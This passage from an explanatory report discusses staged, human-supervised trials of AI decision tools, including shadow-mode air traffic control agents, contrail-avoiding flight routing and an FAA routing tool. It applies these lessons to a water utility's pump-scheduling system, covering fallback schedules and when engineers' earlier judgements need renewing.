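The next step for the air traffic agents is a "shadow mode" trial, which Karp and Iannotta describe in *Aerospace America*. An agent receives live aircraft positions and sends its instructions to simulated aircraft, while human controllers direct the real ones. The researchers then compare the two. Data flow only one way, so a fault in the trial can't reach the control room. The team planned the trial for 2026, and Keane and colleagues still described it as an aim in January of that year.

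In an earlier trial with recorded flights, an agent controlled one layer of airspace above London while human controllers handled the layer above and commented on the agent's work. Controllers' comments have also exposed mistakes in the simulator, such as aircraft entering from unrealistic places.

The duty engineer should write the evening's pump schedule before seeing the system's, so that the two are independent. The pumps run on the engineer's schedule, so the utility still has to simulate how the tank would have behaved under the system's. The trial therefore reveals little new about hydraulics. It is better at exposing problems with live data, such as a dead sensor, a late forecast or an out-of-date maintenance log. Even ninety evenings without a fault would not rule out a fault rate of about one a month.

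### Limited use with a way back

The Bluebird agents are far from this stage. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) says that live use would take substantial technical validation and regulatory effort. Two plans for AI tools that advise people rather than replace them show what a limited start might look like.

Operation Blue Skies will use AI forecasts to steer flights over the North Atlantic away from air where they would leave warming vapour trails. Controllers will change altitudes by only about 2,000 feet, on winter evenings and nights when traffic is light. The Week's *Operation Blue Skies* reports an expected total of about 10,000 flights. The National's *Flight path changes aim to cut planes' climate-warming contrails* (2026) reports that Imperial College London will assess the results independently.

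The US Federal Aviation Administration plans to start using its new routing tool at three major airports around Washington, D.C. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that builds the tool says human traffic managers will decide whether to follow each recommendation. A local member of Congress objects that his constituents will be "guinea pigs". Human approval is a safeguard only if the managers have enough time and information to reject a recommendation.

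Blue Skies is the better example for the utility to follow, because its changes are small, demand is low and somebody else assesses the outcome. The utility could begin on mild weeknights and add one harder condition at a time. Each evening an engineer should prepare the usual schedule, so that the duty engineer can switch to it at once. The trigger in the table is 3.3 metres rather than 3 so that the switch happens while there is still time to act. The staff should practise switching before the first night.

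### When old judgements stop being valid

Passing these tests shows that the system suits the network as it is now. Later changes can make an old judgement wrong, or leave it correct but no longer useful.

| Change | Effect on old comparisons | What the utility should do |
|---|---|---|
| Crews can restart pumps remotely in 30 minutes | Choices based on a three-hour delay may now be wrong | Repeat those comparisons |
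| A new pump replaces pump 3 | Choices based on its bad bearing no longer apply | Remove them and ask about the new pump |
| A new rule raises the minimum level to 3.5 metres | Many compared schedules are now forbidden | Change the automatic check and compare schedules near the new limit |
| New housing raises demand by 15% | Choices are still right but cover too few busy days | Buy comparisons at higher demand |
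| Electricity prices double | Choices still hold if the reward model receives costs in dollars, but may mislead if it receives energy use | Recalculate the costs, then check for schedules outside the range already judged |

The reasons engineers gave on their forms make the affected comparisons easier to find. If 90 of the 400 training answers mention the crew's delay, repeating those comparisons takes 22.5 hours and costs $2,700.

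When the effect of a change is unclear, the engineers can judge 20 old pairs again under the new conditions, which takes five hours. If they normally repeat their own choices 85% of the time, about three answers will differ by chance. Seven or more would differ by chance only about 2% of the time, so a result that high would justify a larger set of new comparisons.

A brief disturbance doesn't require new judgements. Guo and colleagues suggest reconsidering a wireless network's slower decisions when traffic or service requirements change persistently, and leaving moment-to-moment variation to faster programs. Similarly, the utility can leave one hot week to the existing system, but has reason to ask the engineers again after several hotter summers. If it then retrains the system on their answers, the new version goes through the same five tests in the same order and must pass the first four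 before it runs any pumps.
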